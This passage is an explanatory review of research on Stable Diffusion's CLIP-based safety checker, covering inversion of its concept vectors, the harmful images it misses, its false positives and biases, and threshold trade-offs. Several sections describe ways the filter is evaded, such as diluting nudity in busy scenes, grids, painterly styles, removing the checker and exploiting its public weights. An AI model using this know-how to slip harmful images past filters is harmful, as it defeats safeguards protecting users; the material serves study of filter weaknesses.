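In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the main Vec2Text experiments and got similar results, with small differences they attributed to missing files. They confirmed that Vec2Text is sensitive to the length of the text. When they tested it on passwords from a 2015 data leak, such as "lamborghin1", it recovered some of the passwords, including hard ones. A designer therefore can't assume that an odd or meaningless string is safe just because it isn't in a dictionary.

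Newer commercial encoders are vulnerable too. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied Vec2Text to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, using texts of 60 to 80 characters and at most five rounds of correction. Ignoring capitalization, it recovered 47.4% of instructions about health and 24.5% of general instructions. The health texts often had standard openings, which may have made them easier to guess. Training the two models for this encoder took about 61 hours on five graphics processors, while the 2022 search took one minute on a single processor. A dictionary attack therefore takes far less computation when the phrases are short.

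These studies concern encoders built for text search, but Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, tested ViT-L/14, the version of CLIP that the checker uses. They encoded 100 picture captions and tried to reconstruct each one from its embedding. Their program starts with random tokens and uses the encoder's gradients to change them step by step, moving their embedding towards the caption's. The reconstructions reached an average similarity of 0.89 but contained only 34.4% of the original words, mostly in the wrong order.

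In one of their examples, which used a larger version of CLIP, the caption described an ugly hotel bathroom. The reconstruction included "ugly", "bathroom" and "gross", along with some meaningless fragments, but not "hotel".

Vec2Text recovers far more, but the comparison is unfair because Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not train a model to do the inversion. Their result still suggests that the 2022 attack succeeded because the phrases were short and predictable, not because CLIP embeddings are generally easy to invert. Longer phrases would probably have hidden the exact wording of the concepts, but the subject would still have been recognisable, since a third of the words is usually enough to identify it.

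### Adding noise to the vectors

A designer could also alter the stored vectors slightly, so that no phrase matches exactly. Morris and colleagues tried this by adding a small random number to every entry of an embedding. When the typical size of these numbers was 0.01, the quality of search results fell by only 2%, while the reconstruction score dropped to 13% of its original value. Seputis and colleagues also found that adding noise makes reconstruction harder, as does storing each number with less precision (quantization).

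Later work weakens this defence. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that first estimates the clean embedding and then inverts it. On noisy embeddings, the attack's score for overlap with the original text was about 154% higher than Vec2Text's.

Against a dictionary attack, noise is even less useful, as a rough calculation for the checker shows. Noise of 0.01 in each of 768 entries adds up to a random vector of length 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28. The similarity of the correct phrase to the stored vector falls from 1 to

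$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.28^2}} \approx 0.96$$

A wrong phrase that previously scored 0.95 falls to about 0.92. The correct phrase still scores highest, so the attacker only has to look for the best match instead of a perfect one. The noise would have to be about 16 times as strong to make these two phrases hard to tell apart. Noise that strong would change the checker's similarity scores for pictures by around 0.16, and new thresholds could not correct for this because the change would differ from picture to picture. The checker would no longer work, since its verdicts depend on differences of a few hundredths.

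A better option is to store vectors that don't correspond to any single phrase. A designer could encode 50 related phrases and keep only their average, or train a classifier on example pictures, as LAION did for its detector. A single phrase would then be unlikely to match exactly, and an attacker would have to guess the whole set of phrases or pictures. However, the words closest to an averaged vector would still reveal its general subject.

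## What harmful images does the checker miss?

The checker has no concepts for most kinds of harm, so it lets through violent or hateful images however clear their content is. It also fails to recognise some of the sexual images it should block.

### Harms that the checker does not test for

When Rando and colleagues generated violent and gory pictures, the checker blocked none of them. It also passed disturbing pictures of human suffering and realistic pictures of famous people in absurd situations. (OpenAI did not allow pictures of real people in DALL·E at the time.) The researchers tried examples and did not measure how often the checker misses such pictures, but it can block a violent picture only if the picture also happens to resemble a sexual concept.

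*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses a much broader definition of unsafe images, taken from OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E. The definition has 11 categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, public and personal health, and spam. The paper scores the checker only on the sexual category. The checker passes a fake picture of a politician if the picture isn't sexual. When it blocks a sexual picture of a real person, the person's identity doesn't affect the decision.

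Violent pictures of children also passed in the 2022 tests, despite the special-care concepts. A special-care match only makes the checker slightly stricter about sexual content. For example, if a violent picture's highest score for any unsafe concept is −0.06, the match raises it to −0.05, and the picture still passes.

### How well it detects sexual images

To build their test set, Qu and colleagues used 158 keywords to search LAION-5B, a collection of images from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images, most of them from Stable Diffusion. The search returned 12,932 different images. Two of the researchers independently labelled each image as safe, unsafe or not applicable. When they disagreed, a third also labelled the image, and the majority label decided. In a second round, the researchers assigned each unsafe image to a category.

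After the researchers removed 2,786 images that they could not judge, such as blurry ones, 10,146 remained, of which 5,060 came from the web and 5,086 from Lexica. The labellers agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of a classifier's apparent errors will therefore be on images that people also disagree about.

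The researchers scored each classifier with F1, which combines two measures. Precision (*P*) is the share of blocked images that are really unsafe, and recall (*R*) is the share of unsafe images that the classifier blocks:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose a collection contains 100 sexual images and a filter blocks 90 images, 75 of them sexual. Its precision is 75/90 = 0.83, its recall is 75/100 = 0.75, and its F1 is 0.79. A filter that blocks everything has perfect recall but can still get a low F1 because its precision is poor. A filter that blocks only one obviously sexual image can also get a low F1, because it misses the rest.

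The table gives the results for sexual images. NudeNet is a nudity detector trained on about 160,000 images, and MultiHeaded is a set of five small classifiers that use CLIP embeddings. The last three are vision-language models, which take an image and a written question as input and reply in text.

| Classifier | Web images | AI-generated images | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checker | 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.785 |
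| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.757 |
| LAION's detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | 0.738 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | 0.624 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.780 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.777 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.847 |

Overall, the checker beat the other three older classifiers and was second only to GPT-4V, a good result for 17 phrases and no labelled training images. But the overall score overstates how well the checker does its job, because half of the score comes from web images and the checker is meant to inspect Stable Diffusion's output. On AI-generated images it came fifth out of seven, ahead of LAION's detector and NudeNet. MultiHeaded, which was trained on only 800 AI-generated images, scored 0.815.

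The F1 scores put an upper limit on the share of sexual images the checker missed, though they don't give the exact share. For a given F1, recall is lowest when precision is perfect, and it then equals F1/(2 − F1). This minimum is 0.57 for the AI-generated images, so the checker missed at most 43% of the sexual ones. For the web images, it missed at most 29%. If the checker also blocked any images that weren't sexual, the actual shares are lower.

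The way the researchers collected the images could have raised or lowered the scores. A keyword search tends to find pictures that clearly match the keyword, and these are probably the easiest for the checker to detect. But some Lexica users may have had the checker switched on when they made their pictures. The images it blocked would never have reached the gallery, leaving a larger share of images that it has trouble detecting.

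### Artistic style and grids

To find out why AI-generated images were harder to classify, Qu and colleagues collected the sexual images that the checker, LAION's detector and NudeNet had misjudged, and grouped them by the similarity of their CLIP embeddings. Two types stood out among the AI-generated images that the classifiers had wrongly passed. Some showed nudity in an artistic style, and others were grids of small pictures, usually four or nine.

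The researchers then tested both explanations. They took realistic sexual and violent photographs that the classifiers had judged correctly and used Stable Diffusion to redo each one as an oil painting at six style strengths. They also made three grid versions of each photograph. After discarding cases where repainting had changed the content, they had 17 photographs and 153 variations. In general, the stronger the style or the finer the grid, the fewer images the classifiers judged correctly.

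This experiment used LAION's detector, NudeNet and Q16 (a CLIP-based classifier for a wide range of disturbing images) because their developers had trained them only on real photographs. It did not include the checker, so the only evidence about the checker comes from the groups of misjudged images, which combine its errors with those of two other systems.

Grids probably affect the checker, because its preprocessor shrinks a grid of nine pictures until each one is only about 75 pixels wide, or roughly five of the encoder's patches. The effect of artistic style is harder to assess, partly because people disagree about whether a painted nude is unsafe at all. Qu and colleagues call this an open question, and they labeled images by content regardless of style. Someone who thinks a filter should allow painted nudes would count some of the checker's misses as correct decisions.

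### Dilution

The checker can also miss nudity when it is only a small part of a larger scene. In one test by Rando and colleagues, who call this effect dilution, explicit images of this kind passed about half the time. The checker receives a single embedding for the whole image, and if most of the image is harmless, the embedding mainly reflects the harmless part.

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, derive this effect from the geometry of the embeddings. Suppose that a picture contains two objects, and that its embedding should be as similar as possible to the embeddings of both and dissimilar to everything else. The best position is halfway between the two, so the picture's embedding is their sum, rescaled to length 1. For a picture with *n* parts whose separate embeddings are *v₁* to *vₙ*, the same reasoning gives

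$$v = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_n}{\|v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_n\|}$$

Suppose that the explicit part of a picture has a similarity of 0.25 to a concept with a threshold of 0.19, and that each harmless part has a similarity of 0.10. Let any two parts have a similarity of 0.47 to each other, the average that Liang and colleagues measured for photographs. By itself, the explicit part is far above the threshold. With one harmless part, the similarity falls to

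$$\frac{0.25 + 0.10}{\sqrt{2 + 2 \times 0.47}} \approx 0.204$$

and the checker still blocks the picture. With two harmless parts it is about 0.187, and the picture passes, although the explicit part has not changed.

Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in everyday photographs from the MSCOCO collection. The more objects a photograph contained, the less similar it was on average to each object's label. Beyond six to eight objects, the average similarity was no higher than for images of random noise.

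The calculation above gives every part of the image equal weight, but CLIP favours the centre. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, tested this with photographs of an object on, beside or under a table or chair. CLIP had to choose, from four descriptions, the one that correctly named both the object and the furniture. The version that the checker uses was right 94.2% of the time when the object was on the furniture, near the centre of the picture, and 76.7% of the time when it was beside or under the furniture. This drop was the smallest among the 17 models tested. A gap between central and off-centre objects remained in a second experiment that kept the objects' size constant.

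Chew and colleagues traced the loss to the step in which the encoder summarizes its patches. The vectors for individual patches still contained information about objects near the edge, but the summary drew mostly on the centre. The checker receives only the summary, so it can't recover anything lost at that step. This research used ordinary objects, so it doesn't measure how often the checker misses nudity near the edge of a picture.

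Dilution also affects much newer classifiers. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* that context still misleads these classifiers, which misjudged between 4.1% and 36% of nude and sexual test images.

### Checking parts of the image

Rando and colleagues suggest two remedies for dilution but tested neither. One is to divide the image into segments and check each separately. A small explicit area would then fill most of its own segment, so the rest of the scene could no longer outweigh it. Research on image search indirectly supports this. In *Patch-wise Retrieval* (2025), embeddings of whole images worked well for finding large or central objects but less well for small or off-centre ones.

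Checking segments takes more computation, because the encoder has to run once for each segment, and it gives the filter more chances to raise a false alarm. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly block nearly 10% of harmless pictures split into ten segments. A segment also lacks context, so a close view of a bare shoulder may look like nudity when the whole picture shows someone in a summer dress. The developers would need to choose new thresholds for segments, and probably stricter conditions for blocking.

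Using the patch vectors that the encoder has already computed would take less computation. Kang and colleagues compare every patch of an image with every word of a description, and train a small network to score the resulting table of similarities. On a test of spatial relations, this raised accuracy from 30.5% to 63.7%, where guessing would give 25%. However, it reduced accuracy at ordinary classification, from 67.7% to 52.9% or less on pictures of flowers. Only a test on a nudity filter would show whether the method improves one.

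### Retraining the encoder

Rando and colleagues also suggest retraining CLIP so that explicit content has more influence on the embedding. Researchers have since retrained CLIP for safety, but often with a different aim. In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) move the embeddings of unsafe content towards those of similar safe content, so that a search engine or image generator built on CLIP produces safe results. They report that earlier methods of this kind substantially reduced CLIP's general accuracy, and that theirs recovers up to 8% of it. An encoder like this would be a poor basis for the checker, which needs safe and unsafe images to have different embeddings.

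In *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*, Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues (2025) tried to make the difference larger. They retrained CLIP on 165,000 sets of matching safe and unsafe images and captions, covering 20 kinds of unsafe content, from nudity to theft and cruelty. Their model, HySAC, places safe content near the centre of a curved space and unsafe content further out. A program can then classify an image without a list of concepts, by comparing the image's distance from the centre with a threshold.

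On 1,000 images of nudity, HySAC missed 0.5% and the safety checker 13.6%. The second test used 442 images, which the supplement to *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* describes as 237 safe photographs without people and 205 unsafe images of nudity, violence or firearms. The two systems were almost equally accurate, at 78.9% for HySAC and 77.8% for the checker, but they made different errors. The published error rates roughly fit these accuracies only if the rates are shares of all 442 images. If so, the checker missed about 98 of the 205 unsafe images and wrongly flagged about 9 safe ones, while HySAC missed about 30 and wrongly flagged about 73. Many of the checker's misses were presumably pictures of violence and firearms, for which it has no concepts.

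HySAC's advantage is smaller than these results suggest, because they come from two different thresholds. The supplement, which lists results for several thresholds, shows that HySAC misses 10.8% of the nudity images at the threshold used in the mixed test, close to the checker's 13.6%. At a threshold that reduces HySAC's false alarms on the mixed set to the checker's level, the unsafe images it misses make up 38.4% of the set, compared with 22.1% for the checker. HySAC covers more subjects, but on these small collections it doesn't separate safe from unsafe images better than the checker does.

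### Would more concepts close the gap?

Developers could add phrases about violence or self-harm to the checker without retraining anything. The image embeddings contain information relevant to such content. Qu and colleagues trained a small network for each of their 11 categories on embeddings from the checker's encoder. The networks reached an overall F1 of 0.859 on held-out images from the same dataset. Their F1 averaged 0.752 on five outside collections, but was 0.365 on one of them, a set of morally positive and negative photographs.

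Unlike a phrase with a fixed threshold, these networks learned from thousands of labelled images. Q16 is closer to the checker's method because it compares an image with two text embeddings, one for acceptable and one for unacceptable content, but its developers adjusted both embeddings using labelled photographs. Its F1 was 0.784 for shocking images, 0.648 for violence, 0.533 for hate and 0.483 for self-harm. Unadjusted phrases would probably do worse. New concepts might therefore catch many gory pictures but would be much less reliable for hate and self-harm.

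Some harms are also difficult to express as a concept. Hateful images often depend on a particular symbol, and Q16 and GPT-4V both passed 58 hateful images in UnsafeBench, some with neo-Nazi or antisemitic symbols. Whether a realistic picture of a politician is deceptive depends on whether the event happened, which may not be clear from the picture alone. Kang and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of CLIP, a single embedding cannot both represent objects correctly and record which object has which property. A concept for an armed attacker and an unarmed victim could therefore also match a picture in which the victim is armed and the attacker is not.

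Adding more sexual concepts would not remove dilution either, because the checker would still compare them with one embedding of the whole scene. Like lower thresholds, more concepts could catch some additional images, but with a greater risk of false positives.

Newer classifiers replace the list of concepts with a written policy. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes standard classifiers as "limited by their fixed vocabularies" and gives a vision-language model ten categories, including propaganda and copyright infringement. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that LAION's detector, an older system, was 85.2% accurate on a collection of sexual images, but 15.1% on violence and 0% on weapons. Their own model can take on a new category from a definition and a few written examples. It did about as well as general models like GPT-4o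 on eight categories absent from its training data, such as gambling and cocaine.

Wider coverage doesn't guarantee better detection of sexual images. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares the checker's UnsafeBench score for sexual images, 0.785, with those of seven existing vision-language models, three of them built for safety. Only one of the seven scored higher, at 0.819. The paper's own model reached 0.890 on sexual images and also covered violence (0.705) and hate (0.506). These scores depend heavily on how the test is set up. LLaVA scored 0.780 on sexual images in Qu and colleagues' test, but a newer version scored only 0.414 in this one.

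Piao and colleagues also tested whether models adjust when the policy changes. They applied five policies, ranging from one that allowed everything to one that prohibited even a kiss, to the same pairs of images. Each pair contained an unsafe image and a copy edited to remove the harmful detail. Under a policy that allowed sexual material but prohibited extreme violence, the best F1 was 0.23. The best average over all five policies was 0.494, only slightly higher than the 0.487 scored by a general model without special safety training. Many of the models seem to apply a fixed idea of what is unsafe, even when it conflicts with the written policy.

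These classifiers also need far more computing power. SafeVision's larger version has about 8 billion parameters, while the checker has about 0.3 billion, judging by the size of its file. Someone running Stable Diffusion on a home computer could have to run a classifier larger than the image generator itself.

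## Which harmless images does it block, and why?

In a 2024 audit, the checker blocked about 1% of everyday photographs, 5% of photographs collected automatically from the web, and 9% of web photographs of children. Some of the blocked pictures showed bare skin, but others showed sausages and doughnuts. CLIP can rate a picture as similar to a sexual phrase because of a shape in the picture, or because pictures like it often appear online next to sexual text.

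### Swimwear, abstract art and a toy cat

Rando and colleagues found their first false positives by chance. They asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of the 15 results, although the pictures were not explicit. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman".

With only 15 pictures, the true rate for this prompt could plausibly be anywhere between 27% and 79%. The difference between Trump and the others is harder to explain by chance. If the researchers also made 15 pictures for each of the other descriptions, a result of 8 against 0 would arise by chance only about twice in a thousand comparisons. But they reported this prompt because its results were surprising, so the test can't show how common such cases are.

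All the blocked pictures that Rando and colleagues published matched the concept "nsfw", and some also matched "uncensored" and "18+". All three are labels for adult material, and CLIP had apparently learned to associate Trump's appearance with pictures labeled this way.

Rando and colleagues also tested two abstract images that a Twitter user had shared. Both matched a special-care concept and the unsafe concept "nude", and one also matched an anatomical term. CLIP produces an embedding for every image, even one that depicts nothing, and that embedding can lie close to a concept by chance. The special-care match may also have contributed to the other matches, because it lowers their thresholds by 0.01.

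In *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker*, a thread on the fast.ai forum, a user reported a similar case after training Stable Diffusion to draw a particular toy cat. The checker accepted the cat on a bicycle but blocked one of the pictures of it flying a plane. Another user suggested that the words in the prompt were close to those of adult content. But the checker never receives the prompt, so the words could matter only through their effect on the picture.

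Some reports probably have a different cause. When the checker blocks every picture, it is more likely to be receiving damaged images than to be too strict. Ventura, in *Potential NSFW content was detected in one or more images*, got a black square for every prompt, including the tutorial's astronaut on a horse. Kelmeilia, in *Very strict NSFW censor*, had the same problem with an astronaut on Mars and suspected that a graphics card fault had turned the whole image green. If so, the image that the checker wrongly blocked showed no astronaut.

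### The 2024 audit

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested the checker, which they call "CLIP-distance", on tens of thousands of photographs. They compared it with LAION's detector and with NSFW-CNN, a conventional image-recognition network that does not use CLIP. They set a cut-off of 0.7 for both LAION's detector and NSFW-CNN.

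Leu and colleagues used two collections that contain people, MSCOCO and Google Conceptual Captions (GCC). MSCOCO shows everyday scenes, and a program gathered GCC's images from the web. Other researchers had already labelled the people in both by perceived gender and skin tone, and those in GCC also by perceived age. Leu and colleagues used only photographs in which everyone had the same label. As a control, they added photographs from PASS, a collection without people. They assumed that none of the photographs was unsafe, so they counted every flag from a classifier as a false positive.

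| Classifier | No people (11,685 photos) | MSCOCO (11,628 photos) | GCC (11,106 photos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checker | 131 (1.1%) | 144 (1.2%) | 520 (4.7%) |
| LAION's detector | 1 (0.01%) | 249 (2.1%) | 834 (7.5%) |
| NSFW-CNN | 10 (0.1%) | 49 (0.4%) | 68 (0.6%) |

(The percentages here follow from the counts. Leu and colleagues print 0.397% for NSFW-CNN on the control set, which doesn't fit its 10 errors.)

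The control set provides the clearest evidence of error because its photographs contain no people and so are very unlikely to show nudity. The checker still blocked one in 89 of them, so Boykis's blocked dolphins are not very surprising. It blocked MSCOCO images at almost the same rate, which suggests that people in everyday scenes add little to the risk of being blocked. LAION's detector, by contrast, flagged only one photograph without people but more than a thousand with them.

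The higher rates on GCC are harder to interpret because a program gathered its images from the web and may have picked up suggestive ones. Leu and colleagues mention that some of the flagged images had a more sexually explicit tone, so some of the checker's 520 apparent false positives may have been correctly flagged.

### Gender, skin tone and age

The next table gives the share of GCC photographs in each group that the checker and LAION's detector flagged.

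| Group | Photos | Safety checker | LAION's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 4,037 | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Men | 7,069 | 4.1% | 0.7% |
| Lighter skin | 8,607 | 5.2% | 8.4% |
| Darker skin | 1,048 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Children (0–14) | 745 | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| Young people (15–29) | 2,535 | 6.8% | 12.3% |
| Adults (30–64) | 2,980 | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Seniors (65 and over) | 223 | 5.8% | 0% |

The gap between the rates at which the checker flags photographs of women and men is too large to be chance, but it did not appear on MSCOCO, where both rates were 1.2%. LAION's detector had a far larger gap, flagging photographs of women 28 times as often as those of men on GCC and about six times as often on MSCOCO.

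Filtering a collection of images can reduce the share that show women, and the size of the effect depends on the detector. The GCC photographs in the audit include 1.75 pictures of men for every picture of women. Removing everything the checker flags would raise that ratio to 1.78, while using LAION's detector instead would raise it to 2.14.

Leu and colleagues tested which parts of a picture affected the verdict by hiding random areas and recording how the result changed. For LAION's detector, the resulting heat maps nearly always highlighted faces, especially women's. In one picture, the detector reacted to a woman's face although a man beside her was wearing much less. If most of the sexual images in its training data showed women, the detector could have learned to treat a woman's face as a sign of sexual content. Faces affected Stable Diffusion's checker less. Most of its concepts don't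 mention women, but some refer specifically to women or girls, and those may explain part of its gap on GCC.

The result for skin tone is based on little data. The checker blocked 1.6% of the photographs of people with darker skin, which is only 17 photographs, and the collection has about eight times as many photographs of people with lighter skin. On MSCOCO, the checker also blocked people with lighter skin more often (1.6%, against 0.7% for darker skin), but Leu and colleagues advise caution. The figure for seniors is even less certain because it represents 13 photographs, and the difference from the rate for adults could easily be due to chance.

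Photographs of different groups can also differ in clothing, setting and pose, so the audit can't show that gender or skin tone itself caused a block. The swimwear test was tiny, but it was better designed to test this because it changed only the person in the prompt.

Leu and colleagues did not measure how many unsafe images each classifier missed. They explain that reliable collections of such images are lacking and that downloading and keeping them raises ethical problems. A filter that blocks nothing has no false positives, so NSFW-CNN's low false positive rates don't show that it is the best of the three.

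### Sausages, bananas and doughnuts

The checker blocked pictures of sausages, bananas and doughnuts, and heat maps showed that it reacted mainly to the hole in the doughnuts. The other two classifiers flagged none of the pictures that contained only food. All three flagged some pictures of people eating, but the checker reacted mostly to the food, while NSFW-CNN reacted mostly to the mouth and face.

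Leu and colleagues treated the 17 concepts as unknown and guessed that some described similar shapes. The recovered list supports this guess, since six of the concepts name body parts. The heat maps come from selected examples, so they show what kinds of errors occur but not how often.

A cosine similarity combines everything a picture and a phrase have in common into one number. A similarity of 0.20 to an anatomical term might come from the body part itself, from an object of similar shape, or from a style of photograph that often appears with such words online. The checker uses only that number, so it can't distinguish between these causes.

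The checker has no harmless labels, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a photograph of a sausage has a similarity of 0.27 to "a sausage" and 0.20 to an anatomical term whose threshold is 0.19. An ordinary zero-shot classifier with both labels would choose "a sausage". The checker has only the anatomical term, so it blocks the picture. Adding common foods as harmless labels might prevent such errors, but a picture that contained both food and nudity could then pass.

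### Why pictures of children?

The special-care adjustment may explain the high rate among children. Leu and colleagues don't mention the adjustment, but it was presumably active because they used the checker as its developers supplied it.

A rough calculation shows that the adjustment is large enough to explain the difference. The highest of a picture's 17 scores decides the verdict. Suppose that these highest scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that without the adjustment the curve would be the same for children as for adults. The checker blocks 4.0% of the adults' pictures, so the blocking point is 1.75 standard deviations above their average score. For the children, at 9.1%, it is 1.33 standard deviations above. If every child's picture matches a special-care concept, the adjustment of 0.01 has to account for the difference of 0.42 standard deviations:

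$$\sigma \approx \frac{0.01}{0.42} \approx 0.024$$

The average highest score for adults would then be about −1.75 × 0.024 = −0.042. These values are plausible because the two pictures in the Hugging Face log had highest scores of −0.033 and −0.023, well within the range such a curve would produce.

Other explanations also fit. Many of the flagged pictures of children showed babies in nappies or without clothes, so the checker may have reacted to bare skin. One of the unsafe concepts is about children, and an innocent picture of a child partly matches its wording. The developers gave this concept the highest of the 17 thresholds, 0.22, perhaps to reduce such errors.

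Bare skin may not be the whole explanation. LAION's detector examined the same photographs, using image embeddings from the same type of encoder, and flagged only 1.2% of those showing children. The embeddings therefore seem to contain enough information to recognise most of these pictures as harmless, so the checker's higher rate probably has more to do with its concepts and its adjustment than with the encoder.

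Anyone with the photographs could settle the question by running the checker with and without the adjustment. The adjustment would account for those blocked only when it is on.

The developers deliberately made the checker stricter with children, so they may well have wanted it to block some of these images, such as an innocent generated picture of an unclothed baby.

### Measurements on generated images

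The audit used photographs, but the checker is meant for AI-generated images. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026), a study of how unsafe training data affects image generators, ran it on 7.94 million images from the newer generators FLUX and Midjourney. The checker flagged 2.43% of them, or about 193,000.

Friedrich and colleagues also classified every image with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that checks for nine kinds of unsafe content, including nudity, violence and weapons. The checker flagged about 2.1% of the images that LlavaGuard labeled safe. That was roughly 165,000 images, or 85% of everything it flagged.

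LlavaGuard makes mistakes too, so some of these images may not be false positives. Of the images LlavaGuard rated safe, at least two of the other three classifiers (the checker and two more) flagged only 80,366. The checker alone must therefore have flagged at least 84,000 images, or about 1.1% of the whole collection. This is close to its error rate on photographs without people.

When nearly all images are harmless, a filter that wrongly blocks only a small share of them can still block more harmless images than sexual ones. If 100 images in a batch of 10,000 are sexual, a filter that catches 80 of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest will block 198 harmless images, which is more than two thirds of all the images it blocks.

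The checker flagged 1.18% of 1.5 million real web photographs, so its false positives can't have exceeded that share. This is much lower than the 4.7% on GCC, probably because the photographs came from a more carefully filtered collection. The collection's own sexual-content score was at most 0.5 for every image.

### Good enough to warn, too crude to measure

"Safe Latent Diffusion", a paper on steering Stable Diffusion away from nudity and violence, counts how many inappropriate images remain. It does not use the safety checker for this count because the checker's high false positive rate makes it unsuitable for such detailed work. The paper does describe the checker as suitable for warning users and for keeping potentially inappropriate images off the screen.

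Both judgements make sense, because how much an error matters depends on what the filter is used for. A user who gets an unnecessary black square can try another seed. In an experiment, false positives obscure the effect researchers want to measure. Suppose that a safety method reduces the share of sexual images from 5% to 1%, and that a filter catches every sexual image but also flags 4.7% of harmless ones. The share of flagged images would fall from about 9.5% to 5.7%, which would make the true reduction of 80% look like 40%.

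The researchers instead used NudeNet and Q16 together, and counted nudity only if genitals were visible. By that narrow standard, some of the checker's correct blocks would also count as errors. They acknowledge that Q16 is also conservative and flags some unobjectionable images. They reported no measured error rate for the checker.

In an interview with the conference magazine CVPR Daily, two of the researchers described a user who asks for an "Asian woman", gets a black image and doesn't know why. The user can't tell whether the checker blocked a harmless image or correctly blocked nudity that the user never asked for. Stable Diffusion can produce such nudity because of its training data. The same researchers examined the training images closest to the word "body" combined with the names of 50 countries. On average 22% were explicit, but for Japan the figure was over 90%.

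### Moving the thresholds

The bell curve from the calculation for children also gives a rough estimate of how false positives and missed images change when developers move the thresholds. The table below uses the curve for adults for harmless pictures. For sexual pictures, it uses a curve of the same width, positioned so that the checker misses 13.6% of them, the share it missed among the 1,000 nudity images in Poppi and colleagues' test.

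| Change to all thresholds | Harmless pictures blocked | Sexual pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 lower | 18% | 3% |
| 0.01 lower | 9% | 6% |
| None | 4% | 14% |
| 0.01 higher | 1.5% | 25% |
| 0.02 higher | 0.5% | 40% |

These estimates come from a simple model, and nobody appears to have published measurements to check them against. They illustrate how sensitive the checker is, since a change of one hundredth roughly doubles one kind of error and halves the other.

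Stability AI faced the same trade-off with LAION's filter, which it used to remove adult images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. According to its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the filter greatly reduced the number of people in the data, and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Pictures of architecture and landscapes improved. This fits the audit, in which LAION's detector made nearly all its errors on photographs with people. For version 2.1, the company made the filter less aggressive and trained the model further.

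The trade-off is strict only for a fixed classifier. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three other classifiers on 3,173 artistic nudes from WikiArt, 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had censored, and 3,043 pornographic images, counting all the art as safe. The dating app Bumble's classifier flagged the least art, 7.4% of the WikiArt nudes and 21.5% of the censored works, but it also missed 28% of the pornography, so it was more permissive in general rather than better at recognising art.

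NudeNet, however, flagged fewer harmless images than the third classifier, OpenNSFW2, and also missed slightly less pornography. It flagged 8.0% of the WikiArt nudes, compared with 35.8% for OpenNSFW2, and 34.7% of the censored works, compared with 47.9%. A better classifier can thus reduce both kinds of error, which moving a threshold can't do.

Developers of the checker could also adjust its thresholds one by one. The published swimwear pictures all matched "nsfw", so a higher threshold for labels such as "nsfw" might have let some of them through. Real nudity would often still match one of the concepts that describe bodies, so the checker might miss less of it than if all 17 thresholds rose together.

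A modified copy by littletry, *littletry/nsfw-filter-custom*, has a single setting that makes the filter less strict about unsafe concepts but doesn't change how it detects special-care concepts. This should reduce false positives in general, but the thresholds would still be 0.01 lower for pictures of children than for other pictures.

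## What do public weights mean for the checker's robustness?

Someone who runs Stable Diffusion on their own computer can leave the checker out, so they have no need to fool it. Its robustness matters when a service uses it to screen other people's pictures. Users of such a service can download the same checker and study it, and changes too small to notice in a picture can change whether the checker flags it.

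### Who runs the checker

Removing the checker takes little skill. *Lesson 9 official topic*, a thread on the fast.ai forum, reports that version 0.5.1 of diffusers introduced a simple way to load the model without the checker. According to the thread, this should be done only for research, because doing it in a public service might breach the model's licence. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, warns in its review *Stable Diffusion* that anyone can easily remove the model's protections or go back to older versions.

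A service that runs the public checker on its own servers can stop users from switching it off. In *Safety checker is way too sensitive*, Krebzonide complained that an online demo on Hugging Face was blocking harmless pictures. Krebzonide copied the demo, disabled the checker, and got nearly identical pictures that weren't sexual. The hosts still kept the checker on in the original demo because they had found that the model sometimes produced sexual images without it. Users can't change what runs on the server, but they have white-box access to the same filter at home, where the service won't notice.

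With a private checker, users see only the verdicts. Every attempt to get around it has to go through the service, which can keep records, limit requests and close accounts. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* describes filters on prompts and outputs in the company's hosted applications.

According to Replicate's *safety checking*, the hosting company turns on a safety checker for everyone who generates pictures with certain models on its website. Developers who use the same models through its API can turn the checker off and use another, so whether a picture gets checked, and how well, depends on the developer's application.

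### What the recovered words added

The developers withheld only the words that the checker's concept vectors stand for. CompVis distributes the checker's weights, including the concept vectors and thresholds, in the same repository as Stable Diffusion 1.4. The checker uses only these to classify a picture, so they are enough for an attacker to calculate how changing the picture would affect the result. Knowing that a certain vector stands for "nude" doesn't make this calculation easier.

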